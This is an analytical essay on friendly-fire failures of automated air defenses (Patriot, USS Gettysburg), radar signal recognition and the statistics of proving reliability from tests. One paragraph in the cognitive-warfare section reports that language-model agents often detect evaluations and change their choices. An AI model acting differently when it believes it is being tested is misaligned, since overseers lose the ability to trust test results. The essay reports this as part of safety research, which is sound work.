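The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had received little training in recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. People launched the missile, but the crew had almost no information beyond the wrong label and the on-screen symbol that the automation supplied.

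### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Of these cases, the second shootdown comes closest to a failure of a war setting. Hawley recounts that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while the control computers stayed in automatic mode. A computer could then decide to engage a target, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

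Electromagnetic interference later caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

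Every part of the system did roughly what its designers intended. The order would have been harmless preparation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with an engagement already waiting, it amounted to an order to fire. Commanders had created this combination of settings during the war as a safety measure, so the crews had probably never practiced it. A dry run with the launchers disconnected would probably have shown the problem within minutes, but the settings were a stopgap adopted in the middle of an invasion.

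It is hard to say that any person decided to shoot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not destroying the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging unfairly with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board's public summary confirms that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile, but says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The detailed sequence of events therefore depends largely on Hawley's account.

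The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the decision largely took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### What exercises had already shown

Some of the problems seen in the 2003 war had already appeared in peacetime. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" in the war and had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. Hawley adds that operational tests between the two wars had produced some of the same kinds of incidents as 2003. Such incidents were still happening in tests of later Patriot software when Hawley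 wrote in 2017, especially when events did not follow the script.

Peacetime use had exposed much of the danger, and the Army and its partners had tolerated it. When an IFF reply fails in an exercise, the failure goes into a report and no one is hurt. Fixing this kind of fault depends less on new tests than on giving someone the money and authority to act on the results of the old ones.

The same board also found that commanders tended to assume Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft were routinely sharing and matching their tracks, although the links and software for this largely didn't exist. The board recommended giving operators more control over what the system did.

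Hawley's account raises a doubt about that remedy, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over in seconds. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Before 2003, training relied too much on rote drills, and soldiers moved on before they became really proficient. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's labels, but as of 2017 it had not made the training much longer. More human involvement could also leave a crew overwhelmed in a large missile attack if it insists on checking every target.

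### Two of eleven, or two of 41,000

In 2003, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by mistake, two friendly aircraft. The mistakes were 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008) called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board compared the same two mistakes with some 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, or one mistake per 20,500 flights. The board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error could lead to a shootdown.

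Both figures are correct. The first gives the chance that a Patriot launch was a mistake, and the second gives the chance that a flight ended with a Patriot hitting a friendly aircraft. They differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2% of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft, even though the equipment would have been no better at telling a Tornado from a missile.

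The rate per engagement matters most to an officer deciding whether to allow the next launch, while the rate per flight is more useful to a pilot. A pilot who flew 30 missions at that rate would have had about a 1 in 680 chance of being hit by a Patriot, assuming the same risk on every flight. The Tornado that a Patriot shot down was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the campaign.

To keep mistaken engagements to 1% of the total against the same nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, some 22 times better than it achieved. A largely automatic protocol therefore suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war the Army fought.

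A peacetime exercise is more likely to reveal the common faults that lead to an accident than the accident itself. If a system wrongly engages one friendly flight in 20,500, an exercise with 500 friendly flights would have about a 2% chance of producing even one such mistake. The same exercise could easily reveal that IFF replies were failing, since that happened far more often.

### A good first performance

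The new PAC-3 interceptor did well in the same war. Older Patriot interceptors explode near their target, while the PAC-3 has to hit it. The Arms Control Association credits it with two of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot destroyed. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

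*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected that Patriot had trouble with cruise missiles that flew close to the ground, and that Iraq had fired slower missiles that were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991. The Defense Science Board accepted that these slower missiles didn't break up in flight as Scuds had. It still considered them somewhat demanding targets because they had short ranges and the coalition wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

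Two hits can't establish how reliable an interceptor is, but they show that new equipment can work the first time it is used in combat. The PAC-3 that hit the F/A-18 also worked, in that its seeker searched for a target and found one. Testing an interceptor against missiles shows whether it can hit the target its crew launches it at, but the failures of 2003 were in the system's target selection, before launch.

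### USS Gettysburg

On 21 December 2024 the carrier *Harry S. Truman* launched its first strikes against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis fired back with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected by the crew of the *Gettysburg*, the cruiser in charge of the carrier group's air defense. At about 11:25 p.m. UTC, already 22 December locally, the cruiser fired missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s as they came back to land.

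The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, and everyone survived. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Marine Corps Times, which drew on the 152-page investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

The ship's equipment for recognizing friends had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots. That outage can't explain the mistake by itself, though investigators found that the link generally performed poorly. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system was worse. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes findings that the displays sometimes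 showed old information and that the system didn't always match IFF replies to the ship's other tracks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives a secondhand figure of 11 identification failures a day.

A new team had taken over in the ship's combat information center while the jets were returning (The Washington Times, 2025), and its members didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. Their not knowing was more dangerous than the fault itself, because operators who think the system is working take a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft may be hostile, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Radar information was also limited, because the crew had reduced the ship's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar.

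The group had also practiced little together. The *Gettysburg* spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier's group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes. One strike group official told investigators that they would have liked a group exercise of more than two days, because they never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training as a contributing cause. It also cites poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning crew members did too little to challenge a doubtful decision.

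At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed cruise missile was showing up as friendly, and soon afterward someone on the radio told the cruiser to stop shooting. The battle watch captain then gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute of the first warning, so an order in the fifth minute couldn't have saved the first jet, and even a fast one might have come too late. The delay mattered mainly for the aircraft still in the air, including the third jet that the ship had targeted. Only the crew's judgment prevented another launch during that time.

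The *Gettysburg*'s combat system, Aegis, can fire automatically, but according to the published findings, the captain decided to fire. Investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The automation contributed by giving the captain a false picture of the situation. But a rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented these shots, since a human had approved them.

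The *Gettysburg* shootdown is thus mainly a case of known faults that people had stopped treating as urgent, in a group that was new to heavy combat together. The public findings do not attribute it to a war setting. Combat did reveal how widespread one fault was. An officer told TWZ that after the shootdown, the Navy discovered that ships "across the board" had trouble getting IFF to work properly with other systems. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But the cruiser's own crew had seen the symptoms for weeks without reporting them properly to their superiors.

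Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, acknowledged that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. A bad data link, an unreliable IFF display or a short training period might each have been acceptable alone, but apparently nobody had considered their combined risk before the strikes began.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that the cause was under investigation. "Air defenses" suggests missile batteries on the ground, so the incident may look like another case for this list. At least one commentary, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, drew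 a lesson about AI from it.

Two days after the losses, however, the Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with the initial reports as saying that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. TWZ could not confirm this but thought it was consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft and the survival of all six crew members (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). If the report is right, a pilot fired the missiles, and the incident may have little to do with automated air defense. In December 2026, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still described the losses as apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defenses. Until investigators publish a cause, the case can't be used as evidence for or against any claim about unexercised settings.

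## How recognition systems handle enemy signals they have never seen

Twelve American F-35s arrived in Germany in February 2022, eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine. They patrolled NATO's eastern border and recorded the signals of air defense systems in Ukraine and in Kaliningrad, a Russian province between Lithuania and Poland. According to Defense News (2023), their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, said that an F-35 failed to identify an SA-20, a long-range Russian air defense system, although intelligence had located it and he was sure what it was. He said the SA-20 was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before." The jet flagged the object, and people updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft, which allowed NATO aircraft to identify and locate the system.

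A modern recognition system can therefore fail to identify a familiar weapon even when people know where the weapon is. The case is weaker evidence about reserve modes, because Andrle said "potentially." An incomplete library entry, a recent Russian upgrade or a weak signal could have caused the same failure. The published account also leaves out how long the update took and whether anyone tested it before loading it.

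The circumstances also helped. The jets weren't fighting, so their crews could wait for new data, and they had intelligence to check the jet's identification against. If an SA-20 had been somewhere unexpected and the jet had identified it as something harmless, probably nobody would have noticed.

### Matching a signal to a threat library

A warning receiver picks up pulses from many radars mixed together. It usually records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, length, direction and strength, according to *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026). Software then sorts the pulses into separate streams, ideally one for each radar. Traditional methods look for regularity. If pulses at the same frequency arrive from the same direction every 500 microseconds, they probably come from one radar.

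The receiver then compares each stream with its threat library, which on the F-35 is part of the mission data file. A very small invented library might have two entries:

| Entry | Frequency (GHz) | Pulse length (microseconds) | Pulse interval (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance radar | 5.1–5.3 | 1.0–1.4 | 200–210 |
| Coastal surveillance radar | 5.5–5.7 | 0.6–1.0 | 480–520 |

If the missile crew switches to a reserve mode at 5.4 GHz, the signal fits neither entry, and the receiver can report it as unknown. But if the reserve mode uses 5.6 GHz, pulses of 0.8 microseconds and an interval of 500 microseconds, it fits the coastal radar's entry perfectly, and the receiver reports a harmless radar without indicating any uncertainty.

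Analysts can widen the ranges in an entry so that it still fits when a radar changes slightly, but wider ranges also fit more things other than that radar. The Patriot that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a description of anti-radiation missiles broad enough to include a descending friendly jet.

A reserve mode can also defeat the sorting step, which comes before the receiver consults the library. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that software-controlled radars can change their settings from one pulse to the next, which makes conventional sorting fail. One such radar could also imitate several radars at once, so a crew might see five unfamiliar emitters on the display when there is only one missile radar.

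### Why a classifier mislabels a new signal

A learned classifier replaces the analysts' ranges with a neural network trained on labeled recordings. In their survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the task as choosing the type that most likely produced a signal from a predefined set. The network gives each type *k* a score, *z*ₖ, and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

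*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

The probabilities always add up to one, so none is left over for a type that isn't on the list. They also depend only on the differences between the scores. If a signal from a known radar scores 4, 1 and 0 for three types, the first type gets a probability of 94%. A new signal that resembles none of the three might score −2, −5 and −6. The differences are the same, so the first type gets 94% again.

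A classifier of this kind mislabels every new signal because the correct label isn't among its options. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) describes this as forcing an unseen signal into a known category. *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a military force could mistake an unknown threat for a familiar one and choose the wrong defense.

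Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal the problem because they use the same signal types as the training data. If one in five signals in a war is of a new type, a classifier that scores 99% on such a test can be at most about 79% accurate, and all the additional errors are on the signals the enemy has hidden most carefully.

### Letting the system answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition adds "unknown" to the possible answers. The simplest method labels a signal unknown if its highest probability is below a threshold, though the 94% example shows how this can fail. OpenMax adjusts the scores to set aside some probability for an unknown type. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to compress an image of each signal and rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild known types well, so a large error suggests a new type.

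All these methods need a threshold. Suppose a receiver scores each signal's familiarity from 0 to 100 and flags everything below the threshold as unknown. Known signals average 80 and new ones average 50, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. In one day of peacetime patrol, the receiver picks up 1,000 known signals and 10 new ones.

| Threshold | Known signals flagged by mistake | New signals missed |
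|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 23 | 1.6 |
| 65 | 67 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 159 | 0.2 |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 adds 11 false alarms for each additional new signal it catches. Raising it from 60 to 65 adds 48, and from 65 to 70 adds 208. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed signal does and how many alarms the crew can investigate.

It also depends on how common new signals are, which a war can change overnight. With the threshold at 60, only about 27% of the peacetime alarms are real, so the crew may learn to dismiss them. If the enemy then switches on its reserve modes and 300 of the day's 1,000 signals are new, 94% of the alarms are real. The crew would have to handle more than 250 real alarms, and the receiver would still misidentify about 48 new signals as known ones.

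The example uses the same distribution of familiarity scores for peace and war, but the distribution may change because heavy jamming and noise can make a known radar look unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues warn that some open-set methods borrowed from image recognition label many noisy copies of known signals as unknown. An enemy can also deceive a recognizer. According to *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), small changes hidden in a jamming signal can make a network misidentify it with high confidence, so a confidence threshold wouldn't catch the error.

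### Experiments under changed conditions

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open-set methods on recordings of real WiFi transmitters in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*. They trained networks to recognize 37 devices by small quirks in their hardware, then tested the networks on 114, 77 of which were new. They also switched to a different receiver, which distorts signals in its own way, and gave each method 20 labeled samples from it per known device.

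They compared the methods using thresholds set separately for each receiver to accept 90% of the known devices. OpenMax wrongly accepted 26% of the signals from unknown devices on the original receiver and 76% on the new one, while their own method accepted 2.6% and 4.7%. OpenMax did worse on the new receiver because known and unknown devices had become harder to tell apart, not because of an outdated threshold.

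The large gap between the methods shows that good design helps. But WiFi devices don't try to hide, and the best method needed samples of every known device recorded on the new receiver. A military could collect such samples from its own radios much more easily than from an enemy's radars.

In *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023), Wu, Li and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten simulated radars by the intervals between their pulses. In the training data, 20% of the pulses were missing and there were 40% as many false pulses as real ones. One standard network was 94.2% accurate under the same conditions, but its accuracy fell to 52.2% when half the pulses were missing and there were 80% as many false pulses as real ones.

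The same network's accuracy was also lower, at 87.0%, when the signals were cleaner than in training, which suggests it had partly learned the interference along with the radars. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly adding and removing pulses during training, which raised accuracy in the worst conditions to 72.6%. All ten radars were in the training data, so the task was easier than recognizing a reserve mode.

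Sorting the pulses is also far from solved. Agnihotri and Kaur tested a network on simulated recordings with up to 110 transmitters, in short segments that usually contained about nine active radars. Its best F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned pulses, was 0.58. The same configuration scored 0.73 on their own artificial streams, even with heavy noise, so a good result on one simulator may not carry over to another.

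Hardware quirks might help identify a radar in a reserve mode, since a radar that changes its waveform still uses much of the same equipment. White and colleagues recorded 12 radios of the same model, bought in one batch, transmitting two radar-like waveforms in a shielded chamber. Their best network could tell the radios apart almost perfectly when the signal was strong, but did little better than guessing when the noise was as strong as the signal. They trained and tested on a single recording session. They also recorded the radios a day later and after warming them on a hot plate, but have not yet tested a network trained on the first session against those recordings. They reported results for each waveform separately, so their results don't show whether a network that had learned a radio from one waveform could recognize it from the other, which is the most important test for reserve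 modes.

Most research in this field relies on simulated signals because militaries keep recordings of real radars secret. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) write in *RadarML* that very few studies of radar signal recognition use measured data. They published about two million measured waveforms to help fill the gap, but they made them in a chamber and took many of the designs from open literature. Military laboratories have better recordings of enemy radars than university researchers do, but even they can't have recordings of a mode that an enemy has never transmitted.

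Researchers usually simulate new signals by leaving some known types out of the training data. *Seeing Radio* (2026), which tested models that interpret images of signals, found that accuracy fell from 89.55% to 78.90% when training left out 16 types. However, the models chose from a list that still included the names of those types, and a reserve mode wouldn't be on the list. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a radar could reject unknown aircraft under jamming, but used the same four kinds of jamming in training and testing. Both studies took their test conditions from a catalog of published types. An enemy can design a reserve mode to resemble something harmless, so these experiments probably underestimate how hard it is to recognize one.

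### Ignoring, asking or acting

An autonomous system needs a rule for handling unfamiliar signals. Suppose the frigate *Alder* detects an approaching missile's seeker transmitting in a reserve mode. If the jammer ignores signals it can't identify, the missile approaches unjammed. The same rule would be correct if the signal came from a merchant ship's new radar.

The jammer could instead leave the decision to an officer. That works well when the signal comes from a distant radar and the officer can check it against other sensors or call another ship, but badly against a missile that will arrive in 83 seconds, especially if the officer sees only the word "unknown" and a bearing.

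Another option is to act on the nearest match. If that match has a 70% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only if a mistake would do less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct action would do good. A short burst of jamming may often meet that standard, though the wrong technique could fail or give an incoming missile a stronger signal to follow. Launching a missile at what may be an allied aircraft doesn't meet it. The jammer can't rely on the classifier's own probability here, because a classifier can assign a 94% probability to a match even when the signal resembles nothing it was trained on.

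The answer "unknown" isn't necessarily safe either. The *Alder*'s wartime rule treats unknown aircraft closing fast as hostile. If engineers improve the recognition software so that it returns "unknown" more often instead of guessing, and nobody changes that rule, the ship may fire at more friendly aircraft. Engineers therefore need to test the recognizer together with the rules that use its answers. They can also give each action its own default, so that an unknown signal permits jamming but not a launch. A run-time limit, a simple separate mechanism that blocks actions outside set bounds, can enforce these defaults.

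### How fast people can reprogram

The F-35 update near Ukraine was an example of reprogramming, which militaries want to do much faster. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing updates electronic warfare equipment on aircraft including the F-35. *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for 'wicked threats'* (Demarest, 2023) describes the goals of its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov. Aircraft such as the B-52 and F-15 used to get updates every three months. Koslov wanted to collect a new signal, change the software and send the update to the front within three hours, but called this a "moonshot." The wing handles more than 70 systems with different timelines, and the older ones are harder to update.

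Even a three-hour update would come far too late to help the first ship or aircraft that encounters a new mode, but it could protect the rest of the force. If an enemy had twelve reserve modes and introduced a new one whenever its opponent learned to counter the last, the modes would last three years against quarterly updates but only a day and a half against three-hour updates.

The speed of updates depends on communications, because the wing brings data from its modern aircraft back to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where engineers work on it. In a major war, an enemy would try to jam or cut the links that carry the data. In the Defense News article, Andrle also said that the F-35 needs a constant connection less than people had thought, which helps small units operate from remote airfields. But the jet still needs a connection to receive a new library.

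Faster updates also leave less time for testing. If engineers take an hour to analyze a signal and another hour to write the change, a three-hour cycle leaves at most an hour to test and deliver it. An error missed in testing could cause the same failure on every aircraft that receives the update. Trying the update on a few aircraft first would reduce that risk, but it would leave the others exposed to the enemy's new mode for longer.

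### Systems that adapt during the fight

"Cognitive" electronic warfare aims to reduce the delay further by letting equipment adapt on its own. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes such systems as working in a cycle of perception and action. A jammer might try one technique on an unfamiliar radar, observe whether the radar's behavior changes, and then keep the technique or try another. A cognitive radar can also adapt to a jammer, for example by redesigning its pulses to avoid the jamming. The survey also describes radars that balance exploring new strategies with improving the ones that already work.

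A jammer that tries its techniques one after another could be fast enough to matter in a first encounter. If it has 20 techniques, only one of which works, and each takes two seconds to try, it will find the right one in 21 seconds on average and 40 at most, faster than any engineer in Florida could.

However, the jammer needs reliable feedback, and it may be hard to tell from the outside whether a radar has lost its target or its crew is only pretending. Trying many techniques to find one that works also reveals several secret techniques to the enemy, and some may disrupt friendly radars.

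Adaptation also creates behavior that nobody has tested. Engineers can test 20 fixed techniques one at a time, but there are nearly 1.9 million ways to try five different ones in a row. If the jammer can also invent waveforms, engineers cannot list every case to test. When a cognitive jammer faces a cognitive radar, each keeps changing in response to the other. Restricting the jammer to tested techniques would make its behavior easier to predict, but a new enemy mode might then defeat all of them.

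Software agents built on language models add a further difficulty because they often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, cheema adds.

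## What a count of successful tests can prove

If engineers test a reserve mode many times without a failure, they can calculate the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with those results. This limit applies only to the conditions they tested, and it is still fairly high after a few dozen tests without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a mode fails on a fraction *q* of its demands, meaning the occasions when it has to work. If the trials are independent, it passes one trial with probability 1 − *q* and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A mode that fails half the time has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten trials in a row, so ten clean trials make that failure rate very implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

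(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

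If a reserve mode completes 30 test runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per run is at most about 10% (9.5% without the 3/n approximation). The bound falls to 1% after 300 runs and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the computer used to shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. If such a system fails a test, its engineers have to correct the software and restart the count from zero.

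### What the count takes for granted

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, sets for using this kind of bound. There must be more than 100 trials and no failures, so 30 laboratory runs wouldn't be enough. The trials must be independent, the testers must be able to detect any failure, and the mix of trials must match the mix of demands in real use.

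Tests are easiest to make independent when the system restarts from the same state before every demand, as reactor protection software normally does. But a thousand short tests of Patriot, each beginning with a restart, would have missed the clock error at Dhahran. Repeating the same test can also inflate the count. If engineers play the same recording of a missile's seeker to a jammer 30 times, the software will probably do the same thing each time, and they will learn little after the first run.

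The Mark 14 torpedo's testers couldn't recognize a depth failure because their recorder shared the torpedo's defect. More tests with the same recorder would have lowered the calculated bound on the failure rate without making the torpedo more reliable.

### Why peacetime service says little about an unused mode

A system's operational profile is the mix of situations and demands it meets in use and how often each occurs. War can change this profile suddenly. Suppose the frigate *Alder*'s air defense system has handled 100,000 routine demands on patrol without a failure, and its reserve mode has passed 30 laboratory runs. When war begins, the reserve mode must handle 60% of demands.

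| | Routine mode | Reserve mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without failure | 100,000 | 30 |
| 95% bound on the failure rate | 0.003% | 10% |
| Share of demands on patrol | 100% | 0% |
| Share of demands in war | 40% | 60% |

Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound for a changed profile. They divide each demand class's share of the new profile by the number of clean trials in that class, then multiply the largest result by three. The routine mode gives 0.4/100,000, or 0.000004. The reserve mode gives 0.6/30, or 0.02, so the wartime bound is 6% per demand. That is 2,000 times the peacetime figure, even though the ship has not changed since the tests.

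Another 100,000 clean demands on patrol would leave the wartime bound at 6%, while another 30 clean laboratory runs would halve it. To bring the bound back to 0.003%, the navy would need 60,000 clean runs of the reserve mode. Even a bound of 0.1% on the reserve mode alone would take about 3,000 clean runs. That is far more than a navy could do in the open without revealing the mode, so it would have to do nearly all of them in closed chambers and simulators.

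A less extreme change in use can also raise the bound a lot. In Bishop and Povyakalo's own example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which involve a rare type of demand. The bound is 0.1% if real use matches the tests, but it rises to 4% if the rare type grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%. Adding 300 tests of the rare type in advance would have kept the bound to about 0.2%.

A sensible rule for ordinary software is to test each feature in proportion to its use. In *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, a background paper on American defense testing, Poore and Trammell (1999) explain that this approach finds the most frequent failures first and gives the most reliability for a limited budget. They add that critical but rarely used features need special attention. A reserve mode is the extreme case, because a test plan based on years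 of patrol logs would never run it.

### A bound is not an estimate

The 6% figure doesn't mean that six in every 100 wartime demands will fail. The reserve mode may have no faults at all. Thirty clean runs are compatible with very different failure rates:

| True failure rate | Chance of 30 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

The result counts heavily against a failure rate of 10% but barely helps to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. An analyst who first considered every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance that the next run fails at one in 32, or about 3%. This estimate depends on the analyst's starting assumption as well as on the runs.

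Mistaking an upper bound on a failure rate for an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the *Alder*'s captain can use an old jamming technique that long experience shows fails 5% of the time, or a reserve technique whose upper bound is 10%. If the captain picks the old one because 5% is less than 10%, the ship may be using the worse technique. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If an interception needs four components to work and each has a bound of 10%, adding the bounds gives 40%, but the true failure rate would be that high only if all four components were near their limits.

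### The limits of testing alone

In 1993 two papers used the same arithmetic to show that the most demanding safety targets are far out of reach of testing. Both considered systems such as airliner flight controls, where a single failure can kill hundreds of people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

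Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly the software improves as programmers remove faults, then extrapolate. In data from one experimental program, the trend reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. If joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably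 not reveal one, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate their rate by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. If an observer starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees the system run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

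*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For an observer who knows almost nothing else about the equipment, 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000. A reserve mode that has run for ten hours without failure in a test chamber has an even chance of lasting ten hours in war and about a 12% chance of lasting three days. Nearly all engineers know more about their own equipment than this observer does, so these figures are too pessimistic for most real modes. Without that additional evidence, however, ten hours of successful testing justify little confidence that a mode will last through wartime use.

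Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Most reserve modes don't need an airliner's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, since a simpler and safer design may be easier for an enemy to defeat. A jamming technique that fails one time in 20 could still be excellent. Automatic launching needs a much lower error rate, because a launcher may have to identify many friendly aircraft correctly. To keep mistakes to 1% of its engagements in 2003, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one per 450,000 friendly flights.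 By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 1.35 million flights without a mistake, and the whole coalition flew 41,000. The 1993 argument therefore applies to some war settings even though their reliability requirements are much less extreme than civil aviation's.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know more about a mode than how many tests it has passed. They may have used the same signal processor for years, or written the software with unusual care. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge. Before the trials, they assign probabilities to various failure rates (the prior), then update those probabilities using the results.

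When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that specifying a complete prior adds assumptions nobody can justify, which can then dominate the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favorable answer.

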